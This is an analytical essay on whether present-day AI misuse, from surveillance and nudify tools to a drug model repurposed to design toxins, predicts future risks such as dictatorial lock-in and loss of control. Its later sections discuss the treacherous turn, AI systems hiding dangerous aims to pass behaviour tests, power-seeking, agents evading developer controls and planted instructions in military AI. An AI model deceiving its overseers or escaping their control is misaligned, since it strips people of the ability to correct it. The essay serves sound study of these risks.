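Philosophers have no accepted formula for telling a good analogy from a bad one, and counting similarities doesn't work. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Those similarities support his conclusion only if they have something to do with life. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the shared features be causally connected to the result in the known case, and that no essential part of that cause be known to be missing in the new case.

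Misuse happens when someone has a reason to do harm and AI removes an obstacle. Applied to misuse, Hesse's requirements suggest four conditions for carrying a lesson over to a later system:

1. The same actors: the same kinds of people would misuse it.
2. The same incentives: they would gain from it in the same way.
3. The same limiting factor: AI removes the obstacle that used to hold them back, such as the cost of paying people to read messages.
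4. The same way of failing: the harm comes about by the same route, such as a working system following a harmful instruction.

If all four conditions hold, misuse today is good evidence about misuse later. As more of them fail, the likelihood ratio gets closer to 1. Two cases from outside surveillance show how much the strength of the evidence can vary.

### A drug-discovery model that looked for poisons

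In March 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues described an experiment in which they took AI that their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, normally used to look for medicines and had it look for toxic molecules instead. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, report that within hours the AI could design thousands of molecules predicted to be at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the molecules.

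The researchers presented the work at a Swiss conference on scientific trends that might threaten national security, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They were not the kind of people who carry out chemical attacks, and their incentive was different too, because they wanted to warn others. They could have run the same demonstration whether or not anyone would attempt an attack, so it is almost no evidence that someone will.

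The limiting factor is probably different too. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has more than enough chemical warfare agents. A would-be attacker has designs to choose from, and the harder part is presumably making and using a weapon without getting caught, which the model did not help with.

This kind of failure does carry over to later systems. Nothing malfunctioned, and Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The information a model uses to avoid a harm may also be enough to cause it, and this applies to general-purpose models too. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for people who use AI in drug discovery. That description seems right about what the technology makes possible, but the experiment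 can't show how likely an attack is.

### Fake sexual images

Tools that make fake nude pictures of real people are a much better guide to later misuse. A user uploads an ordinary photograph, and the software generates a naked body to go with it. El Español's *Las webs que desnudan con IA ya tienen 40 millones de visitas* (2026) explains that the model invents this body from its training pictures, so it isn't the victim's own.

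*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, found 181 websites offering these tools. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, though someone who used three sites may be counted three times. Some charge as little as $1 an image. An earlier ISD study, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, counted almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The two studies covered different numbers of sites, so they can't show how fast use is growing.

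Abuse involving AI-generated images also has many victims. In a survey of more than 7,200 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia, 7% said they had experienced some form of it since turning 18, according to HealthDay's *Sexually Explicit Deepfakes Of Average Citizens Becoming More Common* (2026). Of those, 87% said it had affected their health, relationships, work or another part of their lives.

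Children are victims too. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, judged that 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showed realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). 24.kg's *Дипфейков с обнаженными детьми в мире стало на 8 тысяч 400 процентов* reports that the IWF found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. That comparison leaves out videos, which the 8,029 figure includes.

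These figures are open to the same errors as the surveillance record. The number of sites exaggerates how many people chose to build such tools because, according to ISD, a smaller number of connected groups run many of them. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes one network of more than 400 apps and websites. Some looked like pet-photo editors or language tutors and opened a hidden deepfake tool only under certain conditions, such as when the user arrived through a particular advertisement.

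The number of victims is probably an undercount, since some people never learn that a fake of them exists. This may also skew the figures by gender. ISD found that the tools disproportionately target women, but men in the survey reported more abuse than women. Women may be less likely to find out, or the survey may have picked up more blackmail by strangers, since 56% of victims knew the person responsible only online.

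Even so, all four conditions hold fairly well for general-purpose image models. The same people could use them, with the same motives, which ISD found include sexual gratification, control and public humiliation. Making a convincing fake used to take skill, and with either kind of tool it no longer does. In both cases the harm comes from software doing what the user asked.

This lesson from the narrow tools has already held for more general ones. ISD found articles and forums recommending ordinary AI image editors for undressing people, and those editors seemed to lack safeguards against it. ISD also points to the controversy over Grok, xAI's general-purpose model, and its role in generating sexual images without consent on a large scale.

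The prediction could still fail for a model that reliably refuses such requests, because getting past the refusal would become the limiting factor. Laws may also change the incentives. An EU ban on undressing apps was due to start on 2 December 2026, so its effect is not yet known.

### How much evidence does a grave risk need?

Deciding what to pay attention to is different from deciding how much to believe, because people can sensibly prepare for something they don't expect. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

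One of Price's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the booster seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers there put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. An AI disaster could kill everyone, so Price suggests a much stricter limit. His very crude upper bound on acceptable risk is the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights.

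The two sides of the debate therefore don't need equally strong evidence. Someone who wants the risk taken seriously only has to show that its probability isn't negligible, while someone who wants to set it aside has to be almost certain. For the same reason, hospitals examine people with chest pain even though many turn out not to be having a heart attack. Price criticises *Nature* for telling readers in 2023 to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" when it was nowhere near that certain.

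A simple version of the argument is that a precaution is worthwhile if

probability of the disaster × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

If a loss would be 1,000 times the cost of a precaution against it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 1 in 1,000. In the invented example, the surveillance record gave almost no reason to worry more about AI escaping human control, but the probability of that was still about 22%, far above 1 in 1,000.

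The best objection is that anyone can invent a disaster large enough to make a tiny probability seem important. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but the reward is so large that paying still has the higher expected value. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* adapts the thought experiment to research on human extinction.

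Thorstad (2025) develops the objection in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He is criticising arguments about the far future, not Price, but his point applies here too. People can name endless grave and improbable dangers. His examples include a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and one in which a dictator called Carol tortures every living thing. Most such stories must have tiny probabilities, since they can't all come true. Saying "there must be at least a 1% chance" is therefore a substantial claim that needs its own evidence. Even if each assumption behind a scenario has a 1% chance, the scenario becomes much less likely as independent assumptions are added, and with three its chance is one in a million.

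Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments that such inventions are far less credible than the claims in dispute, and that he used the 1% figure only to illustrate how expected value works. Price similarly answers the mugging objection by saying that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and cites a 2021 survey of people working on long-term risks from AI. Many of them presumably chose that work because they were already worried, so the survey is weak support for any particular figure. But Price also points to leading AI scientists who give reasons for their concern, and nobody has offered comparable reasons to fear the carols.

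Thorstad is right that the size of a disaster can't make it more probable. His objection defeats Price's rule when the only argument for a danger is how bad it would be, but not when informed people have specific reasons to think the danger is real, even if others dispute those reasons. Societies already act on small risks of this kind. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of asteroid defence, which has continued for decades although the risk of a devastating impact is minute.

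Price's rule is easiest to accept when the precaution is cheap, such as paying researchers to study how AI systems might escape control. A government could also propose to prevent such escapes by monitoring everything people do with powerful computers. That monitoring would itself be mass surveillance, and if it could help a ruler stay in power indefinitely, the rule's low bar would apply to that danger too.

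## Could AI surveillance help a regime last indefinitely?

Dictators can lose power when they die, lose a war, run out of money or fall out with their generals, and sometimes when their soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could remove some of these threats, and if it removed enough of them, the result could be lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse.

The argument that this could happen has three premises:

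1. Rulers depend on many people to watch the population, judge who is a threat and enforce orders.
2. AI can replace those people step by step.
3. A ruler who needs few people is hard to remove.

Today's surveillance is good evidence for the first premise and part of the second. It provides little evidence about the third, because no ruler has yet governed with the help of only a few people.

### The people a ruler needs

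*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings. Those supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader who disappoints them. Junior staff matter too. According to *Liberty by Design (Up to Speed Version)*, institutions often avoid breaking the law because employees might refuse to take part or tell the public, and a fully automated institution would have no such employees.

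The same text claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order. The Tiananmen Square massacre suggests this is too optimistic. But the argument only requires that a ruler can't be sure beforehand which units will obey.

One old way for rulers to secure obedience, mentioned in discussion of the essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, is to recruit police from a different ethnic group so that they feel less sympathy for the people they control. Autonomous weapons could enforce obedience on a much larger scale and would be hard to bribe. One reader disputes the history, arguing that liberty grew where the best soldiers were well trained and fairly wealthy, like the heavy infantry of ancient Athens, rather than where armies consisted of interchangeable peasants. On either account, soldiers won rights because their rulers needed them.

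Workers have had similar leverage. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. A general strike would threaten a government much less if its economy ran mostly on AI.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that the more a group relies on AI to keep control, the smaller the group can be, down to one person in the extreme case. His argument requires only AI that does what the group wants, not AI with goals of its own. *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?* lists Ngo among several researchers who mostly study other AI risks but consider surveillance one of the most important dangers from near-term systems.

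### Which jobs AI has taken over so far

| Job | What AI already does | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Matches faces, reads number plates and posts | Home visits, informers |
| Judging | Flags suspects, recommends arrests and sentences | Officials who confirm the decision, sometimes with little thought |
| Enforcing | Very little | Police, prison guards, soldiers |

AI has gone furthest in replacing the people who do the watching. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police were hiring fewer officers a year after they bought face recognition, which is some of the most direct evidence for the second premise. But Xinjiang's authorities still needed a huge staff to visit people's homes and guard the camps, and ICE still turns to local police for help with arrests.

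The present record may therefore understate the risk. If today's surveillance states sometimes hold back or fall, one reason may be that they still rely on human enforcers. The condition about the limiting factor, one of the four for carrying a lesson over to later systems, fails here. Cheap cameras remove the cost of watching people but leave rulers dependent on other people's cooperation, which robot police would make unnecessary. The record is better evidence of what rulers want than of how long they could last. But explaining why evidence might be missing doesn't supply it, so someone who believes the third premise still has to argue for it.

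### What general AI would add

A surveillance system can help a regime find dissidents, but the regime still needs police to arrest them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a dictator who builds a police force and army of completely loyal drones and robots. This would be the largest change, because no human officer would have to decide whether to shoot.

The dictator would also need to collect taxes, run courts and pay pensions. General-purpose models could take over much of this office work. Bullock and colleagues describe a possible government agency that is a single vast AI system and deploys copies of itself as needed. They warn that a very small number of people will end up making the decisions unless people deliberately design such systems to spread control.

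Succession is the hardest problem for most dictatorships, because an heir may be weak or may want reform. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could preserve a regime's values, just as people preserve the texts of constitutions and scriptures. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that the workforce's loyalty never drifted. They recommend *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the best long discussion of the subject. The paper argues that institutions run by sufficiently advanced AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years.

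Copying a model exactly doesn't determine what it will do in new situations. A model loyal to a dead ruler would have to interpret instructions he gave without those situations in mind, and people have fought wars over how to interpret scripture even when its text stayed the same. Identical copies also share their weaknesses, so a trick that works on one robot guard would probably work on all of them.

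It also takes an extraordinary degree of security for a regime to last indefinitely. If a regime has the same probability h of falling in each year, its chance of lasting t years is

(1 − h)^t

Suppose, using invented numbers, that popular uprisings, splits in the elite, war and economic failure each add half a percentage point to h. Unless all four dangers were removed, h would still be at least half a percentage point.

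| Dangers that remain | Yearly chance of falling | Average time in power | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2% | 50 years | 13% | Under 0.001% |
| All except uprisings | 1.5% | 67 years | 22% | Under 0.001% |
| Only war and economic failure | 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| Almost none | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |

A surveillance system that ended all uprisings would give this regime another 17 years on average. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but far from permanent. To reach the last row, the ruler would also have to deal with rival generals, foreign armies and bad economic policy, and cameras help much less with those.

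MacAskill and Moorhouse would count a stable global dictatorship as a grave challenge even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely.

### Getting there without a coup

Some researchers describe how a society could permanently lose its freedom without a sudden seizure of power. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify even if nobody died. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself.

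Their path from surveillance has four steps:

1. Governments adopt AI surveillance and learn much more about the people they govern.
2. Laws and oversight fail to keep up, even in stable democracies.
3. A repressive government uses the tools to tighten its hold.
4. The regime becomes stable enough to last.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that paths like this one don't depend on hypothetical future AI. That is fair for the first two steps, which have already happened in several countries, and for the third, which has happened in Xinjiang. But they say little about how a repressive regime would become permanent, and that last step seems to need either much more capable AI or a lot of luck.

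They also rank this path below others because, in their diagram, surveillance leads only to a stable repressive regime, whereas tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk they consider. They call this ranking speculative, and counting arrows is a poor method because one strong connection can matter more than five weak ones. Other estimates differ a lot. Buck Shlegeris, who works on keeping AI systems under control, considers AI-enabled totalitarianism at least 10% as important as the risks he works on. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* rates the danger of officials misusing military AI to seize power as roughly equal to that of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

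The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates decisive risks, in which a single overwhelming event causes a catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms build up until society can't recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the same division and classes both concentration of power and the lock-in of values as accumulative.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an accumulative path in which people hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose the ability to influence those decisions, and finally lose any realistic way of taking them back. It might start with something like the approval form that Shanghai prosecutors have to fill in to overrule their software. Eventually the prosecutors stop overruling it, and the office stops training people to assess cases by themselves. After 20 years, nobody remembers how. A new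 government that wanted to switch the system off couldn't run the courts without it.

The Shanghai path could leave officials and citizens equally powerless, with nobody in charge. A dictator with robot police, by contrast, would have more control over other people than any ruler in history. The two outcomes could overlap if a ruler came to depend on advice he could no longer check.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent loss, because people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They also caution that evidence for one step in such a story doesn't automatically support the rest. For example, Shanghai's approval form is evidence for the first step but has no bearing on whether a later government could abolish the form.

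### Why such a regime might still fall

The East German government collapsed in 1989 despite the Stasi's huge network of officers and informants. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but that knowledge didn't win the government public support, repair the economy or get the Soviet Union to send tanks.

AI surveillance gives a ruler information, but that doesn't make people loyal. Surveillance may even hide problems from the ruler. People who know the state is reading their messages may stop complaining about food shortages, so officials hear about the shortages too late. One counterargument is that a ruler with automated enforcers would need much less loyalty. East Germany's leaders needed guards who would shoot, and in the end they couldn't rely on them, a problem that no present surveillance system solves.

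Mistakes are another source of weakness. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that software for predicting dissent has the same threshold problem as face recognition, but its false alarms can turn loyal citizens against the government. The article describes governments, such as China's, that swing between strict and loose settings.

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, 5,000 are serious plotters. If surveillance software catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, police get a list of about 504,000 people, more than 99% of them innocent. A stricter setting that wrongly flags only 0.01% puts about 5,000 innocent people on the list, but it might miss half the plotters.

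This is a serious problem for a government that cares about the backlash. But the authorities in Xinjiang locked up huge numbers of people, and no successful revolt followed. General-purpose models could also make the long list more manageable by cheaply investigating each person on it. The article accepts that AI may well make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run.

Many dictators lose power to people close to them. Surveillance can help a ruler watch his generals as well as his citizens, but whoever runs the system becomes a threat to him. Automating the military also creates new threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that insiders could plant secret instructions in military AI and that enemies could hack it and take control. Someone plotting against an ordinary army has to win over its officers a few at a time and risks exposure in every conversation, while an automated army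 might change sides within hours.

Foreign enemies and economic decline could also still threaten the regime, unless one state came to dominate the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is possible if AI makes growth so fast that the leading country pulls far ahead of everyone else. The case for a permanent regime depends heavily on that assumption, and surveillance provides no evidence for it.

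### Democracies with the same tools

Britain has quickly expanded live face recognition, and it still has free elections and courts that can rule against the government. A decade of AI surveillance hasn't turned democracies into dictatorships, which is evidence that the tools don't do so by themselves.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, argue that looking only at the type of regime is a mistake. They compared six systems, including Flock's cameras, Britain's face recognition vans and the IJOP platform in Xinjiang, at ten stages from the first idea to current use. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, though they had expected these features to differ greatly. For example, governments gave administrative records to law enforcement, and officers ignored the rules that were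 supposed to keep a human in charge.

Six systems are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers chose only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control. The study shows that authoritarian practices can exist inside a democracy, but it can't show that they tend to end one.

The greater danger may be an elected leader who decides not to leave office. They would inherit cameras, linked databases and staff who know how to use them. Today the leader would still need police officers to arrest judges and clerks to falsify election results, and some of them would refuse. Democracies may have survived these tools partly because leaders depend on people who can refuse, so their record so far offers only limited reassurance about a government that no longer employs many people.

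### Could the machines refuse?

A general-purpose model might refuse too, although ChatGPT helped with most of the surveillance requests in Hussain's tests. If a developer could train a model to refuse to help with a coup, and the refusal held, every copy would refuse. A coup leader then couldn't switch to another copy the way he could replace a single officer who refused.

The same uniformity makes the safeguard fragile. Human soldiers differ from one another, so a ruler can never remove all their scruples, but he has to retrain or replace a model only once to stop it from refusing orders. Forethought argues that an AI that perfectly follows the wishes of someone planning a coup would be catastrophic even without a technical failure. It adds that AI companies are badly placed to notice such misuse, because government contracts often forbid them to keep data on how officials use their models.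 Legislatures often lack the access or the staff to check.

Refusals could therefore help a great deal, but only if the people giving the orders can't switch them off.

### A state can also be too weak

Bullock and colleagues build on an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies survive only in a "narrow corridor" between two kinds of failure. The despotic Leviathan is a state so strong that it crushes society, and the absent Leviathan is one too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. A society stays in the corridor only if the state and the groups that hold it to account grow stronger together.

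Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bullock and colleagues take to mean AI that performs as well as highly skilled adults on a wide range of intellectual tasks, could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It would make monitoring so cheap that a government could act on every small offence. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police rarely bother with the many people who do this, but American regulators had the software recalled in 2022. If governments enforced every law on people this strictly, outdated laws would become oppressive. They might also become harder to change, since campaigns against bad laws have often begun with people breaking them.

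Citizens, companies and criminals could counter state surveillance by using AI to hide. They could create false identities, build financial structures that no inspector can follow, or have so many AI agents acting for them that the state loses track. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" between those who want to make society easier to monitor and those who want to stay hidden. Digital money has already had both effects. Electronic payments helped governments suppress black markets, while cryptocurrencies gave criminals new ways to launder money.

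The argument usefully corrects the idea that more surveillance technology always means a stronger state. It is less useful for prediction, because nobody can measure how wide the corridor is or where a country stands in it. Bullock and colleagues also don't show that the two pushes would balance. A government can buy more computing power than most of its citizens and can make hiding illegal. A weak state may not stay weak, because people who feel unsafe often vote for more policing.

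### Surveillance as protection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes that last thought much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks what would happen if a future invention let a small group, or even one person, cause mass destruction cheaply. As *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?* notes, governments that believed they lived in such a world would have a strong incentive to use AI to build widespread surveillance.

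Ordinary policing might not be enough to prevent attacks with engineered viruses. If one person in a million would release a deadly virus given the chance, a world of eight billion people has 8,000 potential attackers. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80. Nobody knows in advance who these people are, so targeted surveillance would start too late to stop many of them. This makes the case for watching everybody much stronger than it is for burglary or car theft.

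MacAskill and Moorhouse list surveillance among the technologies that could lock in a regime, but add that it could also expose bioterrorists or a group plotting to seize power. A surveillance system could catch plotters outside the government, but it would be of little use against a president who already controlled it and planned to stay in office illegally.

Bostrom acknowledges that building such a system creates a risk of totalitarian rule, even if its builders never intend to use it that way. His argument supports mass surveillance only if a technology appears that makes mass destruction easy and nothing less intrusive would prevent it. That justification doesn't apply to today's camera networks, because governments built them mainly to deal with ordinary crime, migration or dissent.

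Some of these threats can be addressed with less intrusive measures. Against engineered diseases, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect new pathogens early. Bullock and colleagues point to methods for sharing one necessary fact from a database without revealing the rest, and to legal rules that would let officials breach someone's privacy only in narrowly defined circumstances. None of these measures would stop every attacker. But a dictator would gain very little from inheriting a stockpile of masks, while he could immediately use a network that watched everyone.

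## Does misuse today show whether people can keep control of AI systems?

Misuse of a tool such as a face matcher is poor evidence about whether people could control an AI system that pursues aims of its own. When the platform in Xinjiang flagged people and officials sent them to camps, the software was doing what its operators wanted. In a loss of control, a system would do something its operators didn't want, and they couldn't correct it. Mass surveillance could get much worse without that happening, and it could happen in a country that had never misused AI.

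*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defines a misaligned system as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. Face recognition software mistakenly matched Alvi Choudhury with a burglar, but that error wasn't misalignment in this sense. The software had no plans, so it couldn't have been trying to mislead the police or stop them from switching it off.

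Some narrow systems have done what their developers asked instead of what they meant. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game kept circling the same targets because this scored more points than finishing the race. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) describes an algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead produced a crude radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers.

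These cases are closer to loss of control than camera surveillance is, because the instructions didn't fully capture the intention behind them. But Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) points out that a narrow system can do only limited damage this way, since it works in a single domain. A more general system could pursue a badly worded goal in many more ways. This evidence also comes from games and circuit boards rather than surveillance.

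A general-purpose model can follow its developer's intent while going against its user's, as a language model does when it refuses to help with surveillance. The Pentagon feared roughly this from Claude. People haven't lost control of such a model as long as its developer can still retrain it.

### The people in charge

Misuse of surveillance today is better evidence about how people oversee AI systems than about how the systems themselves behave. Agencies and companies much like today's will probably run more capable systems, and some of today's oversee their tools poorly. DHS launched Mobile Fortify after only a preliminary privacy review. Police in Xinjiang had orders to follow the surveillance platform without question. American officers used Flock's license plate readers to look for protesters and, in one case, a former girlfriend. An agency that deploys a tool before fully reviewing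 it, trusts scores it doesn't understand and then finds new uses for the tool might treat a much more dangerous system the same way.

Krakovna made an early version of this argument. She expected that developers would need to keep a general AI off the internet while they worked on it, and that many would be tempted to skip such precautions because they were inconvenient. She also thought governments and universities might react too slowly if an AI reached human-level ability within months or even years. The surveillance record supports her predictions about how people would behave.

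The record also tests an important assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove itself on less critical tasks before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, and they call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology." In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, so its owners shut it down and redesign it.

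Surveillance agencies have followed this rule only some of the time. Essex Police stopped using live face recognition when they had doubts about its accuracy, but officials in Xinjiang relied on their platform to help fill the camps even though early versions made mistakes.

One of the essay's own examples is also awkward for its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models by describing a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting it. But hospitals found the problem only after they had started using the tool.

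Other industries have done better. Narayanan and Kapoor report that regulators held AI in aviation to existing safety standards, and that the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. These companies had regulators who could stop them and customers who could see a crash. Intelligence agencies and police often work in secret, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their discussion of arms races partly because so much of it is classified. The surveillance record is therefore a better guide than the history of cars and aircraft to how governments would oversee powerful AI in secret, though that history is more useful for consumer products.

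### When the overseer is in danger too

An agency that misuses surveillance usually harms other people, as when the false match harmed Choudhury rather than the police. An agency that lost control of its own AI could be among the victims, which would give it a much stronger reason to be careful. The condition about incentives, one of the four for applying a lesson to a later system, may therefore not hold here.

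How much difference this makes depends on why agencies have been careless. If they didn't care about the people they harmed, danger to themselves might fix the problem. If they couldn't tell when the software was wrong, fear wouldn't help much. There are examples of both. ICE officials who say that an officer may disregard a birth certificate seem fairly indifferent to the person holding it. But the officers who compared Choudhury's picture with the burglar's had no obvious reason to want the wrong man. Flock had a clear commercial interest in keeping strangers out of its cameras, but left some cameras open to anyone.

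An agency acting in its own interest also considers only its own losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system is worth 10 to an agency but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, with losses of 100 for the agency and 100,000 for everyone else. The agency's expected loss is only 1, so it gains by going ahead, even though the total expected loss is about 1,000. Rivalry makes this worse, because an agency that waits may face the same disaster when somebody else goes ahead.

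A more hopeful argument is that AI can cause a catastrophe only if people are reckless, greedy or short-sighted, so guarding against those failings would be enough. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the argument from human frailty. They reply that it becomes trivial if every mistake counts as frailty, that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and that humanity might get only one chance with a superintelligent system.

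The comparison with surveillance is weakest on the point about a single chance. Institutions have mostly improved how they use surveillance after harming someone. The Met tightened its policy after Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo went to court, and Evanston cancelled its contract after officials found that federal agents had used the data. If nobody can correct an AI system after it fails, institutions can't use what they learn from the failure.

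The institutional evidence applies most directly to passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI until they can no longer judge its advice. This has already partly happened in some police forces. The evidence applies much less to systems that resist correction. A careless overseer might miss the warning signs, but carelessness doesn't explain why a system would act against its operators.

### The treacherous turn

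Watching how an AI system behaves now may not reveal whether it will misbehave later. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how such observations could mislead people. In Bostrom's story, driverless cars crash less as they get smarter, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from real data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is." Researchers then test a general AI in a sealed environment. It behaves better as they improve it, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

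The trend breaks because a weak system with harmful aims would gain little by acting on them. Its developers would notice and shut it down. If the system is capable enough to work this out, it does better by cooperating until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperating to acting on those aims a treacherous turn.

An AI can make a treacherous turn without first deceiving anyone. Suppose developers give an AI the goal of making their project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes capable enough to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more fully. Its goal never changed, but the developers had seen only the methods that a weaker system could use.

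To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has dangerous aims, and a safe system passes a behaviour test 98% of the time. If a dangerous system can't hide its aims and passes only 30% of the time, a pass cuts the probability of danger from 20% to about 7%. If it can hide them and also passes 98% of the time, the probability stays at 20%. A pass may therefore be weaker evidence of safety for a more capable system, which may be better at hiding its aims.

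Bostrom's argument is a reason not to take reassurance from narrow systems. A plate reader has no aims to hide, so decades of plate readers working as intended are no evidence that a more general system will do what its operators want. Today's errors are also poor grounds for alarm, because in Bostrom's account smarter systems really are safer up to some point. Better technology may well reduce errors like the one that led to Choudhury's arrest. Neither those errors nor the Met's record of only ten false alerts in a year is evidence of whether a capable system would turn on its operators.

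The treacherous turn explains why good behaviour might be misleading, but not why a system would have harmful aims. The usual explanation is that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any sufficiently capable system will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but denies that systems will therefore seek it. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict catastrophe, we would need a reason to think AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently, and would care too little about the consequences to hold back. Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal argument nor the best-known mathematical theorems provide such a reason.

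He also notes that many examples of faulty goals come from very simple systems, such as a program that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no on moral grounds.

That answer is good evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what it would do, since a system waiting for a chance to act otherwise would give the same answer. Krakovna made the related point that people know what evolution "designed" them to do without making that their own goal. Thorstad makes a good case that the main arguments for catastrophe are incomplete, but this doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is tiny, and he doesn't try to show that it is.

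In 2026, some AI agents got around their developers' controls, as in the incidents described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Such incidents are more direct evidence than surveillance about whether people can keep control of AI systems.

### Is AI a "normal technology"?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society enormously but over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people and organisations staying in control throughout. They think the most important dangers come from people using AI for their own ends, including for mass surveillance, support for authoritarian rule and concentration of power. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

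By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question, which no measurement could do for the risk of nuclear war. The paper treats deception by AI as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI to look for deceit, restrict what the system can reach and add automatic cut-offs that stop it if it misbehaves.

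Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues share parts of this view. In a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, they called extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely and mass surveillance more pressing. They argued that AI will depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres until the whole economy is automated, and that people could intervene at each step towards that.

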